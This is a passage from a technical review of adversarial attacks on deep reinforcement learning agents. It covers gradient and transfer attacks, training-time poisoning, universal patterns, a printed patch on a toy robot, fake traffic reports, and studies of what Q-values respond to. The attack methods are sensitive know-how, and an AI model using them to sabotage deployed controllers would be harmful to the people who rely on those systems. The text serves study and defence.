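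The more recent attacks by Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) and by Schott and colleagues (2026) also targeted simulated robots, so they add no scores for deep Q-networks.

### Deliberate changes and random ones

All these experiments search for harmful inputs. A successful search proves that such inputs exist, and the success of FGSM shows that computing them takes little computation. But a search does not estimate how often a harmful input would arise without an attacker.

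The random-noise column in the table above gives a partial answer. With the same budget as the attacks, noise had no effect on Pong or Freeway and lowered the Road Runner agent's score by about 3 per cent. The largest loss was 23 per cent, on Seaquest, where scores also varied widely from one game to the next. Evidently, few random changes of this size are harmful, as the linear calculation predicts.

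Kos and Song tested increasing levels of noise, brightening each pixel by a random amount between zero and a set maximum. A maximum of 0.02 had little effect on their Pong agent, while 0.05 severely damaged its play. FGSM harmed play with a change of only 0.001, so the noise had to be more than 20 times larger to do harm. For an input of 1,764 numbers, the linear calculation gives a maximum ratio of 42 when each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, so the observed ratio is of the expected order of magnitude. These results cover only independent noise in each pixel, not other natural disturbances that affect many pixels together, such as a change in lighting or a shifted camera.

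Kos and Song also mapped the agent's choices around a single Pong frame, with one axis following the direction of the FGSM attack and the other a random direction. The map showed many small patches with different actions rather than a few large regions, even after they counted actions with the same effect as one. This fits the idea that pockets of error lie close to every frame, but random sampling could also explain it. A3C chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, and each point on the map shows the most common of only seven draws. If several actions had similar probabilities, the map would look patchy even if those probabilities changed smoothly.

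### Are deep Q-networks more fragile than policy networks?

Huang and colleagues found that DQN was more susceptible to attack than the other algorithms they tested, most clearly under infinity-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The algorithms shared the same network design, so that can't explain the difference, but other features of the experiment might.

Each combination had one to three networks, so a single unusual training run could strongly affect the results. The amount of training may also have differed. The TRPO and A3C networks trained for 200 million steps each. For DQN, the paper reports two days of training on a different type of machine but doesn't give the total number of steps.

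The agents also differ in how they choose actions: a DQN acts greedily, whereas TRPO and A3C policies sample actions according to their probabilities. If an attack shifts a policy's probabilities for two actions from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51, the policy's behaviour hardly changes, but a greedy agent with the same preferences would switch to the other action. Part of DQN's apparent fragility could therefore come from its greedy rule rather than its Q-values. One could check this by making the policy networks act greedily too, or by letting the DQN sample from a softmax of its Q-values.

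The softmax that Huang and colleagues used to compute their attack on DQN is a less likely explanation. An attack computed this way can miss the action that is easiest to promote, which would usually weaken the attack and so understate DQN's fragility. FGSM may still have worked unusually badly on the policy networks.

Lin and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had seen one of the clearest differences. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN. That would fit their Pong result, because both algorithms can play Pong almost perfectly. But playing well is not enough to make an agent robust, since the Pong DQN that lost every point at one grey level had a perfect score without an attack. In a later test on Pong, Nie and colleagues'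 DQN failed at a budget that their A3C agent withstood, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also allows a comparison with A2C, a variant of A3C. The table shows scores without an attack and under the director and actor attack.

| Game | DQN budget | DQN score | A2C budget | A2C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 → −21 | 0.0005 | 20 → −13 |
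| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 → 0 | 0.002 | 34,367 → 2,773 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 → 0 | 0.001 | 258 → 71 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 → 256 | 0.001 | 1,615 → 507 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 → 2,304 | 0.005 | 1,752 → 4 |

In every game, the A2C agent faced a larger attack budget than the DQN agent. Any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so a larger budget can't weaken the strongest possible attack. The A2C agents still kept more of their score on the first four games, so the DQN agents were more fragile there. The Seaquest result doesn't show which agent is more fragile, because the A2C agent faced ten times the budget. These results are averages over many games, and they don't measure how much separately trained agents would differ.

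Such differences can be large. Tretschk and colleagues attacked two groups of Pong agents, both DQNs with the same network design, but FGSM forced the desired action far less often in OpenAI's agents. Those agents had trained on 200 million frames instead of 80 million, and their exploration rate had fallen to 1 per cent instead of 10. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that one or both of these differences made OpenAI's agents harder to attack. If so, training choices that have nothing to do with learning Q-values can noticeably change how fragile a DQN is.

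Together, the Atari comparisons make it likely that DQN agents, as researchers usually train them, fail under smaller input changes than policy-gradient agents do. They don't establish that learning Q-values is the cause, because the algorithms also differ in training data, training time and how they choose actions.

Attacks also succeed against policy-gradient agents. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the strongest attack reduced the return of standard PPO agents from 3,168 to 734 on Hopper and from 5,271 to 884 on Humanoid. These robots receive between 11 and 376 numbers instead of a screen image, so an attack can succeed without Q-values or tens of thousands of inputs. However, the budget was much larger, at 0.075 on readings rescaled to a common range. An error of that size in a joint's position can matter for controlling the robot, unlike a change of one grey level in Pong.

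## Attack experiments with limited access and in physical settings

Most of the attacks in the previous section required a copy of the trained network and a program that changed the input during play. An outside attacker may not have access to the weights or enough time to compute a new perturbation for each frame, and some attackers could only change the objects in front of a camera. Researchers have tested attacks under each of these restrictions.

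### Borrowing another network's gradients

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate network on the same task, computes perturbations from that network's gradients and applies them to the target's input. Huang and colleagues tested this attack in two cases. In one, the attacker knows the target's training algorithm, settings and network design, but not its random starting weights. In the other, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either and uses a network trained with a different one.

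The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target. Even so, perturbations computed from a network trained with a different algorithm lowered the scores significantly in most games, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. Under a 1-norm limit, they usually did nearly as much damage as perturbations computed from the target itself.

Huang and colleagues report these results only as plots. The 2022 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports numbers for DQN agents in Pong, Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS. The table shows the reward over the first 500 frames, with FGSM as the attack.

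| Task | Budget | No attack | Target's own gradients | Another network's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 |
| TORCS | 0.1 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 |

The earlier linear calculation shows how similar two networks must be for a perturbation computed from one to work on the other. Suppose all gradients have the same size, and the two networks' gradients have the same sign at a fraction q of the inputs. The perturbation then reduces the gap between two Q-values in the second network by 2q − 1 times the largest possible reduction. For unrelated networks, q is about 0.5, so the attack does no better than noise. If q is 0.55, the reduction is a tenth of the largest possible. In the earlier example, that is 0.11, enough to close the gap of 0.099 in cell A of the corridor.

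Transfer therefore needs only a modest overlap between the networks. Still, it is evidence that harmful inputs don't arise only from one network's starting weights, as isolated spikes in its values might. The overlap must come from something the networks share, but Huang and colleagues' networks shared the game, the pictures and the design, so their experiment can't identify which of these matters. Perturbations also transferred between algorithms, so the harmful directions can't depend entirely on learning Q-values.

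Attacks under the 1-norm may transfer well for a simpler reason. On one Pong frame, the best such attack painted a second ball, which any network that has learned to follow the ball is likely to react to.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) also measured transfer between two Pong DQNs. More than 70 per cent of the perturbations computed for one network affected the other. But both networks had learned from the same stored experience, which probably made transfer easier than between agents that had each played their own games.

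### Corrupting the targets during training

Behzadan and Munir used transfer to attack a DQN while it was still learning. Their attacker can alter pixels but not the score, and doesn't know the target's design or weights. The attack works as follows:

1. Before the target starts, train a DQN on the game with the reward reversed, so that it learns to lose.
2. Train a replica of the target on the observations that the target receives.
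3. At each step, use the losing DQN to pick an action for the next observation, s′.
4. Use the replica to find a perturbation δ of s′ that gives this action the highest Q-value.
5. Pass the altered observation to the target, which stores it and learns from it.

The target's update then uses

y = r + γ max_b Q(s′ + δ, b; θ⁻)

The miniature Pong network from earlier shows the effect. In the current state s, the Q-values of "up" and "down" are 0.7 and 0.6. The unaltered next observation gives a target of 0.891, so the update raises the value of "up". Suppose the perturbation changes the hidden numbers for s′ from (1.2, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.7). In s′, the Q-value of "up" then falls from 0.9 to 0.38, and that of "down" falls from 0.84 to 0.44. The target becomes 0.99 × 0.44 = 0.436, and the error changes from +0.191 to −0.264, so the update lowers the value of "up".

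| Output | Before | After a normal update | After an altered next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(s,up) | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.657 |
| Q(s,down) | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.592 |
| Difference | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.065 |

If later updates kept using this target, the value of "up" would approach 0.436 and fall below that of "down". The mistake would then be in the weights, and the agent could choose the wrong action in s even when the screen is unaltered. The error would also affect the values of states that lead to s, because their targets include the highest Q-value in s.

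Reordering the actions in s′ is not enough to cause this, because the target uses the highest next Q-value, whichever action it belongs to. If the perturbation had changed 0.9 and 0.84 to 0.86 and 0.88, the order would have flipped, but the target would have fallen only from 0.891 to 0.871.

Behzadan and Munir tested the attack on a version of Pong written in Python, with three actions and a simple programmed opponent. A normal DQN took about 1.5 million steps to win 51 per cent of the time. The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below the normal agent's, and the attacked agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

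However, this result doesn't show that the agent had learned lasting errors. The attack never stopped, so the agent was also choosing actions from altered screens, which is enough to make even a fully trained DQN lose. Each altered screen also became the current observation in the next stored experience, so the network may have learned wrong values mainly for altered screens. To separate these effects, researchers could stop the attack, freeze the weights and let the agent play on normal screens.

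### One pattern for every frame

An attacker who can send inputs to a network and read its Q-values can estimate the gradients without knowing the weights. The simplest method raises and lowers each pixel and records how the output changes, which takes 14,112 queries for one image of 84 by 84 pixels. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that uses fewer queries by starting with randomly chosen pixels and then testing the neighbours of those with large gradients. On TORCS, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, testing every pixel reduced the reward from 571 to 12, while the sampling method reduced it to 43 with about 3,500 queries per image. At fifteen decisions a second, even the sampling method would need more than 50,000 queries a second.

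The attacker can avoid most of this work by averaging the gradients over a few frames and adding the resulting pattern to every later frame. On TORCS, a pattern computed from the first ten frames reduced the reward to about 9, whereas a random pattern did no harm. Some frames produced much more effective patterns than others. Among the first 60 frames, the 20% with the most widely spread Q-values produced a pattern that reduced the reward to 30, while the 20% with the least spread produced one that reduced it to 303. In the 2022 version, the researchers also argue mathematically that altering a frame lowers the expected return more when its Q-values are more widely spread.

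A fixed pattern also needs less access to the agent. Many attacks recompute the perturbation for all four pictures in the observation at every step. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) point out in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* that this requires rewriting pictures the agent has already stored. Their attacks alter only the newest picture.

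A budget of about 0.2 grey levels was generally enough to reduce DQN and Rainbow agents to random play when each frame got a new perturbation. A constant pattern needed about 1.5 grey levels under a 2-norm limit, which allows larger changes to some pixels if others change less. Under an infinity-norm limit, a constant pattern did not work against Rainbow on Space Invaders. It makes sense that constant patterns are less effective, because they can use only the part of the gradient that stays similar from frame to frame.

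Hussenot and colleagues also computed a mask for each action, designed to make the DQN take that action whatever was on the screen. During play, a Rainbow agent chose an action and the program added that action's mask to the DQN's input. The DQN took the action Rainbow chose more than 95 per cent of the time and reached Rainbow's scores. The masks were visible, changing some pixels in Space Invaders by up to 75 grey levels, but the researchers judged that they would not affect a human player.

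Small input changes could steer even a DQN with random, untrained weights. With a new perturbation for each picture, changes of about 2.5 grey levels made it play Space Invaders as well as a trained DQN, and changes of 5 made it play as well as Rainbow. A network can therefore be easy to mislead before it has learned any Q-values, which supports the explanation that many small input changes add up. Steering a trained DQN to nearly Rainbow's score took changes of only about 1.5 grey levels, so training may have made the network more sensitive.

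Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, searched for fixed patterns more systematically. Their attacker copies the network and records one game. In two of the attacks, the attacker keeps only the states where the agent's preferences are unusually strong, and adjusts a pattern until it changes the greedy action in 95 per cent of them. One of these attacks uses a separate pattern for each of the four stacked pictures, and the other uses one pattern for all four. A third attack averages gradients, as in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but reuses the resulting pattern in later games.

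The table gives the average scores of DQN agents over ten games with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. The times are for Pong.

| Attack | Pong | Freeway | Time before play | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM, recomputed each time | −21.0 | 0.0 | none | 1.3 ms |
| Averaged gradients | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
| Separate pattern for each stacked picture | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
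| Same pattern for all pictures | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms |

The fixed patterns were almost as damaging as FGSM and about 50 times faster to apply. Tekgul and colleagues rule out FGSM as a real-time attack because computing it takes longer than the agent's response time of 0.4 milliseconds. But the agent decides only every 67 milliseconds, so an attacker who can delay the picture slightly would have enough time for FGSM too.

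An attacker needs white-box access to prepare all these patterns except those that *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* computes from queries. Neither Hussenot and colleagues nor Tekgul and colleagues tested their patterns on a network with unknown weights, though both groups planned to.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues' detector, AD³, checks the order of the agent's actions and doesn't use the pictures. During normal games, it records how often each action follows each other action. If "up" usually follows "up", for example, frequent switches between "up" and "down" are suspicious. The detector compares the current game's frequencies with the normal ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. It raises an alarm if the divergence stays well above its normal range for long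 enough.

In Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks tested without false alarms. In Freeway, it detected the attack without false alarms in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. It worked less well in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had enough actions to analyze. An alarm allows an operator to stop the game before the agent loses, but it doesn't restore good play.

AD³ assumes that the attacker alters the input throughout the game. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by altering fewer frames, but they expect this to weaken the attack. It might not weaken it much, since Lin and colleagues' timed attack did as much damage on average with a quarter of the steps. These experiments don't show whether AD³ would detect an attack designed to evade it.

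### A printed patch and a small robot

A physical attack must also work even though a printer can't reproduce every colour, a camera adds noise, and the picture changes as the robot moves. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested whether an attack could work under these conditions, using a DQN trained to drive an Anki Vector, a small toy robot, around a closed playground. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for a collision.

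The attacker's program searched for an image that would make the network choose the worst action for the original view. It optimised the image over many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast, so that any piece of it might work under different conditions. The researchers then printed the image and placed a piece of it in the robot's view. They tried five positions and 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side.

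| Position of the patch | Success with the network's gradients | Success with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

Losing access to the gradients lowered the attacker's success rate by between 4 and 10 percentage points. Moving the patch away from the front usually lowered it by more. These success rates are also much lower than those of digital attacks that can change every pixel exactly.

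The comparison lacks an important control, a printed picture of the same size not designed to mislead the robot. An unfamiliar object on the wall might confuse a network trained in a plain playground. A robot choosing randomly among three actions would pick any given one a third of the time, so some of the success rates are close to what confusion alone might produce. The patch is also visible, so its success is weak evidence about imperceptible changes.

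In the same paper, the researchers consider changes to the environment a more realistic threat, because an attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software. In TORCS, they searched for road friction and bump sizes that would make the car reach a chosen bad state. The agent's observations in such an attack are accurate, but the car responds differently than it did in training. The researchers tested these attacks only in simulators.

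### Traffic signals, power grids and vehicles

Recent work on applied control uses simulators or laboratory hardware. None of the studies below tested attacks on a DQN in regular use, so they give no estimate of how often such attacks happen outside research.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real junction in Cologne. The signal controller was trained with PPO rather than Q-learning. It receives reports of the queue and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, and chooses a signal setting every ten seconds. The attacker sees only one approach road and can add up to 20 imaginary vehicles to each of that road's two lanes. The table shows approximate average waiting times.

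| Attacker | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 5 s |
| Adds random numbers of vehicles | 10 s |
| Trains a copy of the controller from its visible signals | 15–16 s |
| Always reports the longest queue allowed | 17 s |
| Uses the controller's gradients, with the same restrictions | 17 s |
| Uses the controller's gradients and can change every reading | 56 s |

When the attacker could only exaggerate one road's traffic, knowing the network's gradients gave no advantage over always reporting the longest queue. Limits on which readings the attacker could change mattered far more than access to the network.

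A controller with perfect action values might make the same mistake, because twenty extra vehicles can be a good reason to change the signals. This failure therefore also differs from that of a Pong agent misled by changes of one grey level. In the terms of Li and colleagues' theory, the false report can make two states with different best actions look alike.

In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) ran deep Q-learning with a small network on a microcontroller, using the simple grid game Frozen Lake, and briefly disturbed the device's power supply or clock. Faults during play momentarily changed the chosen action, while faults during training could corrupt the stored weights. The attack needs physical access to the device, and the researchers' program supplied a timing signal that a real device would not provide. The observations stayed correct, so the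 experiment tests the hardware rather than the network's sensitivity to its input.

In a simulator, Slooff and colleagues also tested a traffic-light controller that used a Q-table. A single infinite value in the table increased the total waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4 per cent of the entries. Q-learning can spread such a value because an infinite Q-value in the next state makes the update target infinite too.

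Two studies apply DQNs to power grids. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses Double DQN and alters the agent's voltage readings with FGSM and PGD during training, as a defence. In *ROAM* (2026), DQN and PPO agents defend standard model grids against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. DQN allowed fewer undetected attacks than PPO on the grids with 14 and 57 connection points, and about as many on the grid with 118. This comparison measures how well the agents protect a grid, not whether small changes in their own inputs mislead them.

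Driving research gives a reason to test whole systems, though these examples do not involve DQNs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests three driving agents in the CARLA simulator and measures whether they complete their routes and stay in their lanes, instead of only checking the network's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attack made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Unlike the Atari DQN, such a system has later stages that track objects over time and plan a route, and these can correct a mistake in one picture.

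## Measurements of what the learned values respond to

To find out which parts of the picture change the Q-values, researchers run the trained network on chosen inputs and examine its outputs. To check whether the Q-values of rejected actions are accurate, they make the agent take those actions. Scores under attack don't provide this information, because they only measure how much damage an altered picture can do.

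Most of the results below come from one author, Ezgi Korkmaz. She compares ordinary Double DQN agents with adversarially trained ones, whose training takes altered observations into account. Her main example of these is SA-DDQN, the Double DQN version of Zhang and colleagues' robust training method.

### Blacking out one pixel at a time

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded whether the greedy action changed. If a is the greedy action on the real picture and a′ the greedy action after the change, her measure is

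K = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

Both values come from the unaltered picture. If "up" has a value of 0.70 and "down" 0.60, a pixel that switches the choice to "down" gets a K of 0.10, while one that changes the values without switching the choice gets 0. Adding up K over many observations gives a map of the pixels that can change decisions on their own.

In Road Runner, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen that the player can't enter. In Bank Heist, both kinds of agent were sensitive around the fuel gauge, which may be reasonable because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay along the player's path, while SA-DDQN's formed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates an agent's weak points from the features that matter for playing. The grid could also come from the network's design, since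 the first layer moves across the picture in steps of four pixels. Measuring the grid's spacing would be a simple way to check this.

She compared how concentrated the maps were by dividing the sum of the K values by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels share the effect equally, this ratio is √k, so squaring it gives an equivalent number of pixels out of 7,056.

| Game | Ordinary agent | Equivalent pixels | SA-DDQN | Equivalent pixels |
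|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 20.5 | 419 |
| Bank Heist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Road Runner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 2.0 | 4 |

SA-DDQN's decisions thus depended on far fewer individual pixels. The ratio doesn't measure how large the effects were, because doubling every K leaves it unchanged. Setting a pixel to zero changes it a lot if it was bright and not at all if it was black. These maps therefore provide little information about the effect of changes of one grey level.

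A second map used the cross-entropy between the softmax probabilities before and after the change. It was almost perfectly uniform in every game, with ratios close to the maximum of 84, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the original probabilities. That entropy is the same for every pixel, and when the Q-values are close together, it is much larger than the differences between pixels.

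Korkmaz also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to look for the smallest change to the whole picture that would alter the greedy action. She found such changes for SA-DDQN below 1/255 per pixel, the budget for which that method offers proofs. Each proof covers a single decision, so the attack presumably succeeded on decisions without one. The changes that worked on SA-DDQN had more of their energy at low spatial frequencies than those that worked on ordinary agents, meaning that they varied more gradually across the picture.

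### Combining sensitive directions across frames

The gradient for one frame shows how to change the network's decision in that frame. Korkmaz (2024) looks for a single direction to which the network is sensitive in many frames.

For each observation, the program computes the gradient gᵢ of the softmax cost described earlier, which points in the direction that most quickly undermines the current choice. It then finds the direction z, of length 1, that maximises

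(1/n) Σᵢ (z · gᵢ)²

This is the first principal component of the gradients, calculated without subtracting their mean, or equivalently the eigenvector of L = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ with the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the gradients in three frames are (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 1). Their average is (0, 0.33), because the first two cancel. Squaring removes the sign, so the principal direction is about (0.87, 0.48), close to the line that the first two share. The averaged-gradient attacks in the previous section would miss this line. But a fixed pattern along it would undermine the choice in one of the first two frames and strengthen it in the other, so a strong principal direction doesn't imply an effective fixed attack.

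To compare the directions G and G′ from two sets of frames, Korkmaz calculates how much of the first set's sensitivity the second direction picks up:

Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

Λ is 1 if G′ does as well as G, and 0 if the first set's gradients have no component along G′. The table gives values for ordinary agents. Each set of frames comes from ten games.

| Second set of frames | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner | Pong |
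|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, from new games | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini and Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The first row shows that an ordinary network stays sensitive to the same directions of input change from one game to the next, very clearly in Freeway and less clearly in Pong. In Pong, the direction was concentrated in the area where the agent's paddle moves.

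The lower rows are harder to interpret. Rotating the picture moves the paddle to different pixels, so Λ would fall even if the network still responded to the paddle. An agent that receives altered pictures also plays differently, so it reaches different situations. A fairer comparison would apply each change to a fixed set of recorded frames and rotate the resulting direction back before computing Λ.

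For SA-DDQN, the principal direction was confined to fewer pixels than the ordinary agent's, and they were in different places. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained agents still learn "non-robust features". But this calculation returns a direction of length 1 for any network whose gradients aren't all zero, however small they are, so finding one is not evidence of fragility. The largest eigenvalue is more informative because it measures how strongly the network responds along that direction.

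She also found that SA-DDQN's gradients varied much more in size between states than the ordinary agent's in Road Runner and Freeway, and describes this as extreme instability. Differences between states in the gap between Q-values could produce the same pattern. The gradient of the cost function weights each rival action by its softmax probability. With two actions and a temperature of 1, a rival whose Q-value is 0.04 below the best action's has a weight of 0.49, while one that is 5 below has a weight of 0.007. If an agent had wide gaps in most states and narrow ones in a few, its gradients would vary greatly in size even if its Q-values were equally sensitive to the input in every state.

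### Directions shared between networks

Attacks are a better test of whether sensitive directions matter. Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports that such directions carry over between states, games and training algorithms, while random noise of the same size has little effect. Some of its figures appear in Korkmaz's 2024 workshop paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises her earlier results. In the table, the perturbations come from ordinary Double DQN agents and the targets are SA-DDQN agents. A loss of 100 per cent means the lowest possible score.

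| Target's game | Random noise | From an ordinary agent on the same game | From an ordinary agent on another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| Bank Heist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

An attacker who had never seen the target network, or even its game, could therefore do far more harm than noise does. In Road Runner, the perturbation from another game did more damage than the one from the same game. A network that has never processed a Road Runner screen can't have learned that game's features, so some of the shared sensitivity must come from what the agents have in common, such as the network design or the general look of Atari screens. This agrees with Hussenot and colleagues' finding that small changes could steer even an untrained network.

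### Testing the second-best action

A greedy agent needs only its best action to be ranked correctly. The other Q-values could be badly wrong without affecting its normal score.

*Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested the learned values of non-optimal actions by making agents take their second-ranked action in a growing share of states. Korkmaz averaged the results for each setting over ten games. Ordinary agents and SA-DDQN agents both lost more of their score as the share rose, but SA-DDQN agents lost more. In Bank Heist, the ordinary agent never lost more than 55 per cent of its score, even when it had to take its second-ranked action in a large share of states. Korkmaz infers that ordinary agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately than SA-DDQN agents do.

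The inference is plausible, but the scores measure the accuracy of the Q-values only indirectly. In cell A of the corridor, an agent with perfect values ranks "left" second, so a program that always makes it take its second choice reduces its return to zero. The loss depends on how much the second-best action really reduces the return, as well as on whether the agent identified that action correctly. SA-DDQN may simply visit states where taking the second choice reduces the return more.

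A more direct test would save the game, take the second-ranked action once and then let the agent play normally. The discounted reward from there should match that action's Q-value. Repeating this for every action would reveal wrong rankings and wrong values.

Adversarial training gives a reason to expect such errors. SA-DDQN adds a penalty unless the best action's value exceeds every other action's by a set margin on altered pictures. Suppose the margin is 1 and two Pong actions both move the paddle up, so each is truly worth 0.7, while staying still is worth 0.5. If the first "up" action keeps its correct value, the penalty pushes both the second "up" and staying still down to −0.3 or below. The penalty doesn't affect the order of those two, so the network could rank staying still second without incurring a larger penalty.

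The ordinary part of the loss pulls the values back toward their targets, but the agent rarely takes the rival actions, so there is little data on them.

Errors in the Q-values of lower-ranked actions don't harm an agent that always takes its top action, as long as that action is the right one. They matter if an attack displaces the top action, if a fault or a safety rule blocks it, or if an operator uses the Q-values to judge how bad an alternative would be. They also matter in further training, because an action whose value is wrongly low may never be tried often enough for the agent to learn that it has become the better choice.

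Korkmaz also suggests that a method concentrating on the top action may overestimate Q-values, a known tendency of Q-learning, but she doesn't report how large the error is. The forced-action scores couldn't show its size, because raising the best value by 1 has the same effect on the ranking as lowering all the others by 1. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* observed overestimation on Freeway, which supports the hypothesis more directly, though the observation covers a single episode.

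### Changes that need no access to the network

The attacks described so far used some network's gradients. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, instead applied ordinary image changes, chosen without looking at how the pixels affect the Q-values. Brightness and contrast were changed by multiplying each pixel by one number and adding another. Other changes rotated, shifted or blurred the picture, tilted its perspective, or added artefacts like those of JPEG compression.

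Small changes to the picture often ruined an undefended agent's play. In Bank Heist, where such agents usually score over 1,300, one scored 2 points when the picture was turned by 1.4 degrees and 13 when it was shifted by one pixel in each direction. The shift doesn't change where objects are relative to each other, so a person would play as before. But the network's fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so its output can change a great deal.

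The next table compares three kinds of agent, including agents trained with RADIAL, the adversarial training method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. The figures are again percentages of the score lost.

| Change (Bank Heist; Pong) | Bank Heist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast (×1.2 + 40; ×1.7 + 40) | 97.1 | 88.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
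| Compression artefacts | 98.4 | 96.0 | 100 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective (corner moves 1; 3 pixels) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Median blur (5 × 5; 3 × 3 pixels) | 98.3 | 0.3 | 98.5 | 100 | 80.5 | 90.1 |
| Rotation (1.4°; 3°) | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shift (1 and 1; 2 and 1 pixels) | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nearly every agent collapsed, so these results don't show that one kind is more robust than another. The one large difference favours SA-DDQN, which lost almost nothing to blur in Bank Heist. The same settings had already caused near-total losses in Korkmaz's experiments on ordinary agents, so other agents could hardly do worse.

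Her claim that ordinary agents are more robust is based on a second experiment, in which she varied the size of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made an adversarially trained agent lose nearly all its score but hardly affected the ordinary one. Her plots show that ordinary agents also lost less of their score over a wide range of contrast, rotation and compression settings.

This is compatible with SA-DDQN's resistance to gradient attacks, as an example with invented numbers shows. It assumes that the Q-values respond linearly:

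| | Ordinary agent | Adversarially trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 0.099 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute gradients | 282 | 100 |
| Sum of gradients with their signs | 1 | 100 |
| Worst change of one grey level | 1.11: choice flips | 0.39: choice stays |
| Whole frame darker or brighter by 3.1 levels | 0.012: choice stays | 1.22: choice can flip |
| Whole frame darker or brighter by 20 levels | 0.078: choice stays | 7.8: choice can flip |

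One possible explanation is that the ordinary agent's positive and negative gradients nearly cancel when every pixel changes together, while the other agent's gradients all have the same sign. The second agent is safe against every change within its budget, but a brightness change of 3.1 levels is about three times that budget. Korkmaz's finding that smoother perturbations worked on SA-DDQN fits this explanation, because a uniform brightness change is the smoothest possible perturbation. Her 2024 results fit it less well, because SA-DDQN's principal directions were confined to a few pixels and spread more evenly over the frequencies. Adding up the signed gradients of both kinds of agent would show whether the explanation is correct.

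### Are these changes too small to notice?

Korkmaz describes the image changes as imperceptible and supports this with LPIPS, which measures visual difference using the internal activations of image-recognition networks. In Pong, the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the picture by an LPIPS distance of 0.61. The other changes had distances between 0.01 and 0.25 and did at least as much damage in most cases.

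Some of the changes were mild. In James Bond, multiplying each pixel by 0.9 and adding 20 reduced the agent's score by 91 per cent. Others seem large enough to notice. In River Raid, multiplying each pixel by 2.4 and subtracting 275 set every pixel below grey level 115 to black.

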